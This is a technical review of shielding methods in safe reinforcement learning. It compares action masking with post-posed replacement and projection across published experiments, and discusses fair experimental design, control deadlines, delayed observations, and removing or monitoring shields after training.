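Krasowski and colleagues conclude that replacement performed best on average across the five algorithms. Their main comparison used random replacement and gave every method the naive learning tuple, so the result does not depend on penalties. But the ranking varies by algorithm. With TD3, masking had the highest reward of all variants. With discrete PPO, the unshielded agent did as well as the best shielded one and committed no violations in its final tests. The unshielded PPO and TD3 agents with continuous actions, however, had violation rates of about 95 percent.

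Projection intervened more often than random replacement with all three algorithms, and the gap was even larger with SAC, at 52 percent against 5. The likely reason, which Krasowski and colleagues observed, is that projection moves an unsafe action only to the edge of the safe set. This often leaves few safe actions at the next step, and hardly any after several unsafe proposals in a row. Small numerical errors also made some of the optimisation problems unsolvable, so the shield needed a backup. The researchers advise against projection unless the builder already has a suitable control barrier function or predictive controller.

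### How the box restricts the mask

For continuous actions, this benchmark masked actions with the rescaling formula from the previous section, which excludes any safe actions outside its centred box. Random replacement can choose from the whole safe set. The two methods therefore had the same safe states but not necessarily the same allowed actions, which puts masking, the preemptive method, at a disadvantage.

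The mask also rescales actions that were already safe, whereas a replacement shield leaves them unchanged. Krasowski and colleagues suggest studying whether a masked agent should receive information about how much the mask has reduced its action space.

However, the box can't explain the whole result. Averaged over continuous PPO and TD3, masking and random replacement are practically equal, at about −0.30 and −0.29. In the table, masking falls clearly behind only with discrete PPO, which uses a list of allowed actions instead of a box. The difference is 0.12, with standard deviations of 0.14 for masking and 0.16 for replacement. If those describe the spread between ten training runs, chance could plausibly account for the difference.

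The later masks of Stolz and colleagues, which need no such box, did about as well as random replacement or much better, depending on the task. The 2023 ranking therefore applies to one early mask and does not show a general advantage of post-posed shields.

### Two measures under one name

Krasowski and colleagues also report an "intervention rate" for masking, but they define it differently. For replacement and projection, the rate is the share of steps at which the shield changed the action. Masking never changes a chosen action, so they instead compare the average size of the safe action set during an episode with its size when the quadrotor is at its target.

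The published formula divides the first size by the second, so an agent that stays at the target would score 1. Yet the masked TD3 agent had the best reward and scored 0.03, while the masked agent with continuous PPO had the worst reward of the three masked agents and scored 0.57. The published values make more sense as one minus the ratio, so that a high value means a small safe set.

Even with that reading, the two measures can differ widely. Suppose two agents spend an episode in states where half of the usual actions are safe, and neither would choose an unsafe action even without a shield. The replacement shield's intervention rate is 0, while the mask's score is 0.5. Therefore, the finding that replacement relies much less on its safety mechanism than masking has no clear meaning. The comparison between replacement and projection is sound because both rates count changed actions.

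### What the learning tuples changed

Averaged over all five algorithms, a constant penalty for each intervention gave both replacement and projection their highest rewards and lowest intervention rates. The benefit varied by algorithm, as the table shows. With continuous PPO, the penalty raised the reward of random replacement from −0.39 to −0.28 and more than halved its interventions. With TD3, it slightly lowered the reward and did not reduce interventions.

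Storing executed actions affected PPO as the three-action example predicts. With random replacement, the shield still intervened after training in 86 percent of steps for continuous actions and 82 percent for discrete ones, and the rewards fell to −0.43 and −0.42. With TD3, an off-policy algorithm, the same tuple gave a reward of −0.18 and an intervention rate of 7 percent, both slightly better than with the naive tuple. The choice of tuple can change the reward more than the choice between masking and replacement.

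These extra variants also make the results easy to misread. For each algorithm, the benchmark includes ten post-posed variants and only one mask, so comparing the best post-posed result with the mask gives the post-posed approach more chances to do well.

### Two comparisons from driving

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* also summarises earlier comparisons of masking with projection, including a study of adaptive cruise control in which Brosowsky and co-authors (2021) observed that masking converged slightly faster. Krasowski and colleagues describe this as the only application-specific work in their survey that compares masking with the other methods. Faster convergence in this one task does not imply that masking leads to a better final policy.

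Wang (2022) found the opposite tendency in a different measure. In her vehicle motion-planning tests, an agent with a discrete mask reached its goal less often than one with continuous projection. But the masked agent had only three actions, and Krasowski and colleagues point out that this coarse choice could explain the gap. A car that can only brake fully, keep its speed or accelerate fully may miss a goal that a car with finer control of its speed would reach, wherever the shield is placed.

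### Experiments that changed the time of shielding

Brorholt and colleagues tested five systems: a random walk against the clock, a ball that a player must keep bouncing, a car that follows another as closely as possible, a voltage converter, and an oil pump. They repeated training and evaluation ten times for each setting, with 1,000 test runs per repetition. They report that pre-shielded agents outperformed post-shielded ones.

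As explained earlier, their post-shielded agents had trained without the shield. The comparison therefore changes both the position of the shield and the time at which it is added. For the car, they give detailed figures, including several rules by which the post-shield could choose a replacement:

| Agent | Cost (lower is better) | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the shield | 6,912 | not applicable |
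| Shield added later, random allowed action | 11,371 | 13.5 |
| Shield added later, rule optimised for few interventions | 11,791 | 11.4 |
| Shield added later, rule optimised for low cost | 10,768 | 17.4 |
| Shield added later, agent's preferred allowed action | 11,493 | 14.6 |

The last row partly separates the two changes. A shield that executes the agent's preferred allowed action does the same as a mask on a greedy agent with the same estimates, so this row also describes a preemptive shield added after training. Its cost is only 1 percent higher than with random replacement, although the two correspond to different placements. Training with the shield gave a cost 39 percent lower than random replacement. For this car, when the shield was added mattered far more than its placement.

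The costs also show why the number of interventions is a poor measure of success. The rule with the lowest cost among the late shields intervened most often, and the rule with the fewest interventions had the highest cost.

Brorholt's thesis provides some evidence on the missing case, a post-posed shield that is active during training, from experiments on the random walk and the bouncing ball. When the shield replaces an action, the agent records the replacement's outcome as the outcome of the action it proposed (the naive tuple). Agents trained this way did as well as unshielded agents or better in many settings, while adding the shield only after training sometimes caused a large loss of performance. So post-posed shields also seem to work better if the agent trains with them, but the thesis does not compare them with a preemptive shield.

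### Work since 2024

More recent papers often compare one placement with no shield at all, as Pranger and Könighofer do with their masked PPO agents.

*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) proposes filtering an agent's actions during training as well as afterwards. Its safety filter is a post-posed shield, since the agent first generates an action and the filter then certifies or replaces it. The intended benefits are a higher reward for the agent and filter together, no violations during training, and faster learning because the agent spends its time in safe areas. The paper also warns that the agent may come to depend on the filter.

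For on-policy algorithms, the paper requires storing the agent's original action, not the filtered one. This agrees with the PPO results above. A comparison between filtered and unfiltered training is therefore informative only if the filtered agent uses the right tuple. Otherwise, researchers might blame the filter for damage that the tuple caused.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that using a sufficiently permissive safety filter during training does not lower the performance an agent can eventually reach. In the experiments, SAC agents trained under two kinds of filter matched or exceeded the final performance of ordinary SAC. On the Goal task, the two filters led to nearly identical returns. Constrained policy optimization, which learns to respect a safety constraint but does not block actions, ended with a much lower return on that task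 after the same amount of training.

These results fit the earlier argument that the best return is the same under both placements. If a good algorithm comes close to the optimum under either shield, the final returns will differ little, and the earlier part of the learning curve will be more informative. In this paper, the filter also sped up learning less on Goal than on a task called Circle, so a test on a single task could miss an effect or exaggerate it.

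### Designing a fair test

A fair test has to hold several things equal that the older experiments let vary:

| What to keep equal | How to do it | What happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed actions | Derive both shields from one winning region, and check that they accept the same actions in every state | The box in the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues could exclude actions that replacement allowed |
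| Available actions | Take replacements only from the agent's own set of actions | In the discrete tests of the same benchmark, the failsafe controller could use actions that the agent did not have |
| Time of shielding | Keep both shields on from the first training step to the last evaluation | Brorholt and colleagues mainly measured the effect of adding a shield late |
| Updates per step | Store one learning tuple per step for each agent | The ranking agents of Alshiekh and colleagues could make up to four updates |
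| Tuning | Try the same number of settings for each placement | Ten post-posed variants stood against one mask |

The agents also need the same information. Both should observe the shield's state, because otherwise the process may not be Markov for either of them. A masked agent also receives the list of allowed actions, while an agent behind a post-posed shield has to infer it from experience. The experimenter can remove this difference by adding the list to both agents' observations as a row of ones and zeros. The only remaining difference is then that the masked agent has to choose from the list. Repeating the experiment without this input would show how much the information helps.

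A small environment with a few discrete actions is the best place to start, because the experimenter can compute the winning region exactly and needs no box. With PPO as the common algorithm, four agents would be enough for a first test:

1. One agent chooses from the list through a mask.
2. One proposes any action, and the shield draws again from the agent's policy until it gets an allowed one.
3. One proposes any action, and the shield replaces unsafe proposals with a random allowed action.
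4. One proposes any action, and the shield replaces unsafe proposals with one fixed action per state.

The second agent is a control. If its program stores only accepted draws and uses the rescaled probabilities, it should learn as the masked agent does, apart from random variation. A clear gap between the two would point to a programming error. The other two agents should use the naive tuple, which is correct for PPO. Any difference between them comes from the replacement rule. The experimenter can add penalties in a separate test.

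The experiment should use several versions of the environment with different shares of unsafe actions. In the three-action example, adding unsafe actions widened the initial gap between fixed replacement and a mask. If the same mechanism operates in larger problems, the fixed-replacement agent should fall further behind as the share of unsafe actions grows. If the gap stays constant, something else is causing it.

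To compare interventions, the experimenter needs a measure that applies to both placements, such as the share of actions that the shield forbids in each visited state, averaged over the run. This share depends only on which states the agent visits, so it means the same for all four agents. The share of actions that the shield changes is still useful for comparing the post-posed agents with each other. Reported returns should leave out penalties, because these are training signals and not part of the task.

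The comparison also needs enough runs to detect a difference. Suppose the true difference is 0.12 and the standard deviation between runs is 0.15, roughly the value for discrete PPO in the quadrotor benchmark. With ten runs per agent, the difference would be less than two standard errors. The experimenter would need about 25 runs per agent for an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the 5 percent significance level.

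The experimenter should plot returns against computing time as well as training steps. A mask has to check every action at every step, while a post-posed shield with a fixed replacement checks only the proposed action. If each check takes a millisecond and the agent has 1,000 actions, the mask adds a second to every step, so an agent that learns in fewer steps with a mask could still take many more hours to train.

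## Running the shield after training, and removing it

After training, a shield no longer affects what the agent learns, but it must still produce its output before every control deadline, often for a policy that somebody else trained. If the builder switches it off, the agent's behaviour depends on what it learned about unsafe actions while the shield was on.

### Checking time and the control deadline

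A shield computed in advance from a finite game, like the one for the water tank, only looks up its answer, so it is fast whether it filters actions or overwrites them. The choice affects speed when the shield has to work out at run time whether an action is safe, for instance by predicting every state the action could lead to. Krasowski and colleagues describe how a discrete mask then has to check every action. Action replacement only has to check the action the agent chose and have one safe fallback.

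Suppose a controller has to send a command within 50 milliseconds of each observation. The agent's network takes 10 milliseconds and each safety check takes 1.

| Method | Command ready, 30 actions | Command ready, 100 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mask, with the list computed before the network runs | 40 ms | 110 ms |
| Mask, with the list computed while the network runs | 30 ms | 100 ms |
| Overwrite, with a fallback prepared while the network runs | 11 ms | 11 ms |

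A preemptive shield can compute its list of allowed actions while the network scores the actions, because the agent doesn't need the list until it chooses. With 100 actions, computing the list still misses the deadline. The checks are independent, so four processors could finish them in 25 milliseconds.

A preemptive shield can also prepare its lists before the next observation arrives. Each list depends only on the shield's state and the observation, and the shield's next state is fixed once the agent has chosen, so the shield can prepare one list for each possible observation. With 30 actions and three possible observations, that takes 90 checks, or 30 milliseconds on three processors. The right list is then ready when the observation arrives, and the agent can act 10 milliseconds later. A post-posed shield is 1 millisecond slower here because its check cannot start until the agent has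 chosen. Preparing lists in advance is impractical if the next observation could take thousands of values.

A post-posed shield can also run out of time if it replaces an unsafe action by drawing random actions until one passes the check. Suppose 10 of the 100 actions are safe and 39 milliseconds remain after the first check, enough for 39 draws. In 1.6 percent of interventions, none of those draws will be a safe action, so the shield needs a stored fallback.

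### Decisions based on old observations

Sensors and networks also take time, so the observation may be out of date when the shield receives it. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* handles this by building the worst-case delay into the safety game. The shield has an old state and the actions executed since then, and it allows an action only if that action is safe in every state the system could now be in.

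In the water tank, the shield lets an open valve that is free to change stay open for another second if the tank holds at most 97 litres. If the reading is one second old and the valve was open during that second, the tank may already hold 2 litres more than the reading shows, so the limit on the reading falls to 95 litres. With a two-second delay, it falls to 93.

Two experiments in the paper show how a longer delay makes results worse. In one, the shield had to keep a simulated car from hitting pedestrians, with time steps of half a second. In the other, a robot collected treasures on a grid while avoiding a child that chased it. The grid figures are averages over 100 runs of 2,000 steps.

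| Delay in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to compute the pedestrian shield | 0.8 s | 9 s | 34 s | 119 s |
| Treasures collected on the grid | 42.5 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 26.8 |
| Interventions on the grid | 90.9 | 107.5 | 114.1 | 122.0 |

These grid figures come from shields that choose the replacement action expected to leave the robot the most steps from any unsafe state. The paper also tests choosing the replacement that would tolerate the longest delay. Both rules gave the same action in most states, and the results were similar.

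Moving the shield to the other side of the agent does not avoid this problem. According to *Towards Responsible AI*, pre-shields and post-shields both need the most permissive safe strategy of the delayed game. The same method can help when a mask takes too long to compute. If the shield computes its list of allowed actions from the previous observation, and treats that observation as one step old, it has a full time step for its checks, but its limits on the agent are stricter.

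### Shielding a finished policy

A post-posed shield suits a fixed policy because it needs only the proposed action. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* tests such a shield on the CARLA simulator's standard driver, which the researchers modified to drive recklessly. The driver had not learned with the shield, yet the shielded car avoided collisions in every scenario they tested.

Whether a builder can mask such a policy depends on what it returns:

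| Output of the policy | Masking | Overwriting |
|---|---|---|
| A score or probability for every action | Yes | Yes |
| One action, drawn at random | Only by drawing again until an action is allowed | Yes |
| The same single action every time in a given state | No | Yes |

A supplier who offers the policy as a remote service may return only the chosen action, which rules out an ordinary mask. Even with full access, the policy's probabilities may be a poor guide to which safe action is better. For example, a finished policy might give the unsafe action $c$ a probability of 0.998 and the safe actions $a$ and $b$ probabilities of 0.0005 and 0.0015. The mask rescales the last two to 25 and 75 percent, so the agent mostly executes $b$. But the policy almost never chose either action late in its training, so that training did little to correct their order.

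### Why performance can drop

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* explains that a policy trained without a shield acts suboptimally behind one because the shielded environment differs from the one it trained in. Suppose the brakes of the car approaching the cliff actually deliver 8 metres per second per second, and the car has learned to approach at 30 metres per second and brake 56 metres from the edge, which stops it just in time. The shield has to assume the worst case, in which the brakes deliver only 5 metres per second per second, so it forces the car to start braking 90 metres from the edge.

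At 56 metres from the edge, the shielded car is therefore moving at no more than about 24 metres per second. In training, it always passed that point at 30, so the policy was never trained at the slower speed there. If the car brakes fully at that point, as it learned to do, it stops about 21 metres short of the edge. If its task was to stop at the edge, it now has to start again from a standstill, which it never did in training.

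The number of interventions can understate the damage, because the agent may spend many steps in unfamiliar states after each one. Suppose a shield intervenes twice in 100 steps. The agent spends 2 percent of the run in unfamiliar states if it takes one step to return to familiar ones each time, but 40 percent if it takes 20. The agent could keep learning with the shield in place, but *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* warns that this may take many episodes, each requiring a reset.

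### What training leaves behind

A shield may be worth removing after training because it is too cautious, or because it needs information that is available in simulation but expensive to obtain on real hardware. A policy without a shield is also simpler to verify formally. But Alshiekh and colleagues state that a post-posed shield must stay on after training, whether the agent was punished for its unsafe proposals or received the ordinary reward. Neither method guarantees that the final policy will avoid unsafe actions.

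In the three-action example, $a$ earns −1, $b$ earns −2 and $c$ is unsafe. A Q-learning agent that starts with estimates of 0 keeps the following after training:

| Training | Final estimate for $c$ | Choice without the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | 0, never updated | $c$, every time |
| Shield replaces $c$ with $a$, naive tuple | −1, the same as $a$ | $a$ or $c$ |
| Shield replaces $c$ with $b$, naive tuple | −2 | $a$ |
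| Shield replaces $c$ with $b$, penalty of 1 | −3 | $a$ |

The last two agents behave safely without having learned what $c$ does. Their estimates for $c$ reflect the replacement action, plus the penalty if there is one. In a state where the agent has seldom proposed $c$, the estimate may still be close to 0, so a penalty reduces unsafe choices but doesn't rule them out.

A policy gradient agent trained with a mask keeps an untrained logit for $c$. Suppose training has moved the logit of $a$ to 3 and that of $b$ to −3, while that of $c$ is still 0. With the mask, the agent chooses $a$ 99.8 percent of the time. Without it, the agent chooses $c$ with a probability of 4.7 percent, and has a 99 percent chance of choosing it at least once in 100 such decisions. If there were ten unsafe actions instead of one, each with a logit of 0, the agent would choose one of them 33 percent of the time.

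### Experiments that removed a mask

Huang and Ontañón also evaluated their μRTS agents without the mask used in training. With the mask, the agents had earned 40.0 on every map. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps.

| Map | Return without the mask | Commands to an invalid unit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10 × 10 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 17.4 | 150 |

On the three larger maps, these agents still earned far more than the agents trained with penalties. Huang and Ontañón conclude that masked agents retain some useful behaviour without the mask. The invalid commands in the last column are more worrying for safety. An invalid command in μRTS wastes a turn, so an agent can give 165 of them and still collect resources. If each one were a collision, the first would end the run. Most of the penalised agents gave almost no invalid commands, but on the larger maps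 they had learned little beyond avoiding them.

Carr, Jansen and colleagues, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2023), removed a shield in six grid environments where the agent cannot observe the full state. Their shield tracks all the states the agent could be in and masks any action that might lead to a situation where safety is no longer certain. The agents trained for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method. In two versions, the shield was fully active only for the first 1,000 episodes, then either stopped at once or applied with a probability that gradually fell to zero. Each episode could contain at most one violation.

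| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden removal | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual removal | 27 | 5 |

All 1,867 violations under sudden removal must have occurred in the last 4,000 episodes, a rate of 47 percent. The agent had learned to reach its goals but not to avoid the actions the mask had excluded. Gradual removal worked far better, and the agent's rewards stayed close to those of the agent with a permanent shield.

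The five remaining violations are about one per 1,000 episodes, if the count after learning also covers 5,000 episodes. At that rate, a robot that completes 1,000 trips a day would have an accident almost daily. Gradual removal works by letting the agent experience violations and their negative rewards, so it should be done in a simulator. Carr and colleagues recommend removing the shield where it is overly conservative and a violation would be unfortunate but not critical.

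The most recent test, by Zabounidis and colleagues in March 2026, found the sharpest drop in performance. In Craftax, the return of agents trained with masks fell from between 30 and 46, depending on the network, to −0.9. In the simpler MiniHack corridor, it fell from about 1 to between 0.1 and 0.3. It is unclear what replaced the true masks, because the paper's text describes the masks as removed while its results table labels them as predicted. If the agents ran with masks from an untrained predictor, those masks may have blocked useful actions at random, which could explain why performance fell so much further than in μRTS.

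Agents that also learned to predict which actions are valid did much better. Their loss function gave most weight to errors that would change the policy's behaviour. With predicted masks, they reached returns of 28.6, 36.4 and 43.2 on the three networks, close to the 26.9, 36.7 and 43.9 of agents trained without masks. With a more common loss function that doesn't take the policy into account, their return on the largest network was only 21.2.

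If errors were independent and equally likely for every action, an accuracy of 99 percent over 43 actions would still leave at least one error in about one list in three. A single error in a shield may let through an action that causes an accident.

All three experiments removed masks, so they do not show how an agent trained behind a post-posed shield would behave without it. For those agents, the builder has to rely on the theory above or run a test.

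### Testing removal with the shield still on

Such a test does not have to put the system at risk. Until a post-posed shield first intervenes, a run is the same as it would be without the shield. The share of shielded runs with at least one intervention therefore estimates the share of unshielded runs in which the agent would choose an unsafe action. If the abstraction is correct, no violation can happen without such a choice, so this share also estimates an upper limit on the violation rate without the shield.

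If the shield intervenes in 40 of 1,000 test runs, removing it would lead to violations in at most about 4 percent of runs. If it never intervenes in those 1,000 runs, the true intervention rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To run this test on a masked agent, the tester can replace the mask with a post-posed shield during the test.

### What to log in operation

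A post-posed shield should record the state, the proposed action and the executed action each time it intervenes. For a preemptive shield, the most useful record is the number of actions it allows at each step. The operator of either shield should also check that the abstraction permits each new observation.

| Signal | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Interventions become more frequent | The agent is reaching unfamiliar states, or its task or surroundings have changed |
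| The same intervention repeats in the same few states | The agent is stuck or oscillating at the edge of the safe region |
| Lists often contain only one action | The shield is making most of the decisions |
| A list is empty | The model, its discretisation or an additional filter is at fault, and safety is no longer guaranteed |
| An observation falls outside the abstraction | The model is wrong, or a sensor has failed |
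| An observation is older than the assumed maximum delay | The shield may be checking actions against the wrong states |
| The command at the motor differs from the one the shield approved | Another program is changing commands after the check |

In the CARLA tests, the shield switched on and off several times within a run, particularly with long delays, because it guarded against bad behaviour by the other car that often did not happen. Several short interventions in a row are therefore not necessarily a fault. An empty list of safe actions is always worth investigating, even if nothing bad happens. The pedestrian shield occasionally had no safe action to offer because of rounding in its model of positions and speeds. The car never violated the specification, but in those moments the shield could not guarantee that it wouldn't.

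An observation outside the abstraction should trigger an immediate alarm, because the shield may then stop blocking anything. The operator can often anticipate this by recording how close the system gets to the model's limits. If the tank's fastest logged rise grows from 1.7 to 1.9 litres per second over several months, the valve may be wearing out, and the operator can replace it or compute a new shield before the rise exceeds the modelled maximum of 2.

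For a masked policy, the log can also include the total probability the policy gave to excluded actions before masking. If the policy trained without a shield, this is the probability that a post-posed shield would have intervened at that step. If it trained with the mask, this probability mostly reflects untrained scores, so a high value does not mean the agent has learned to prefer unsafe actions.
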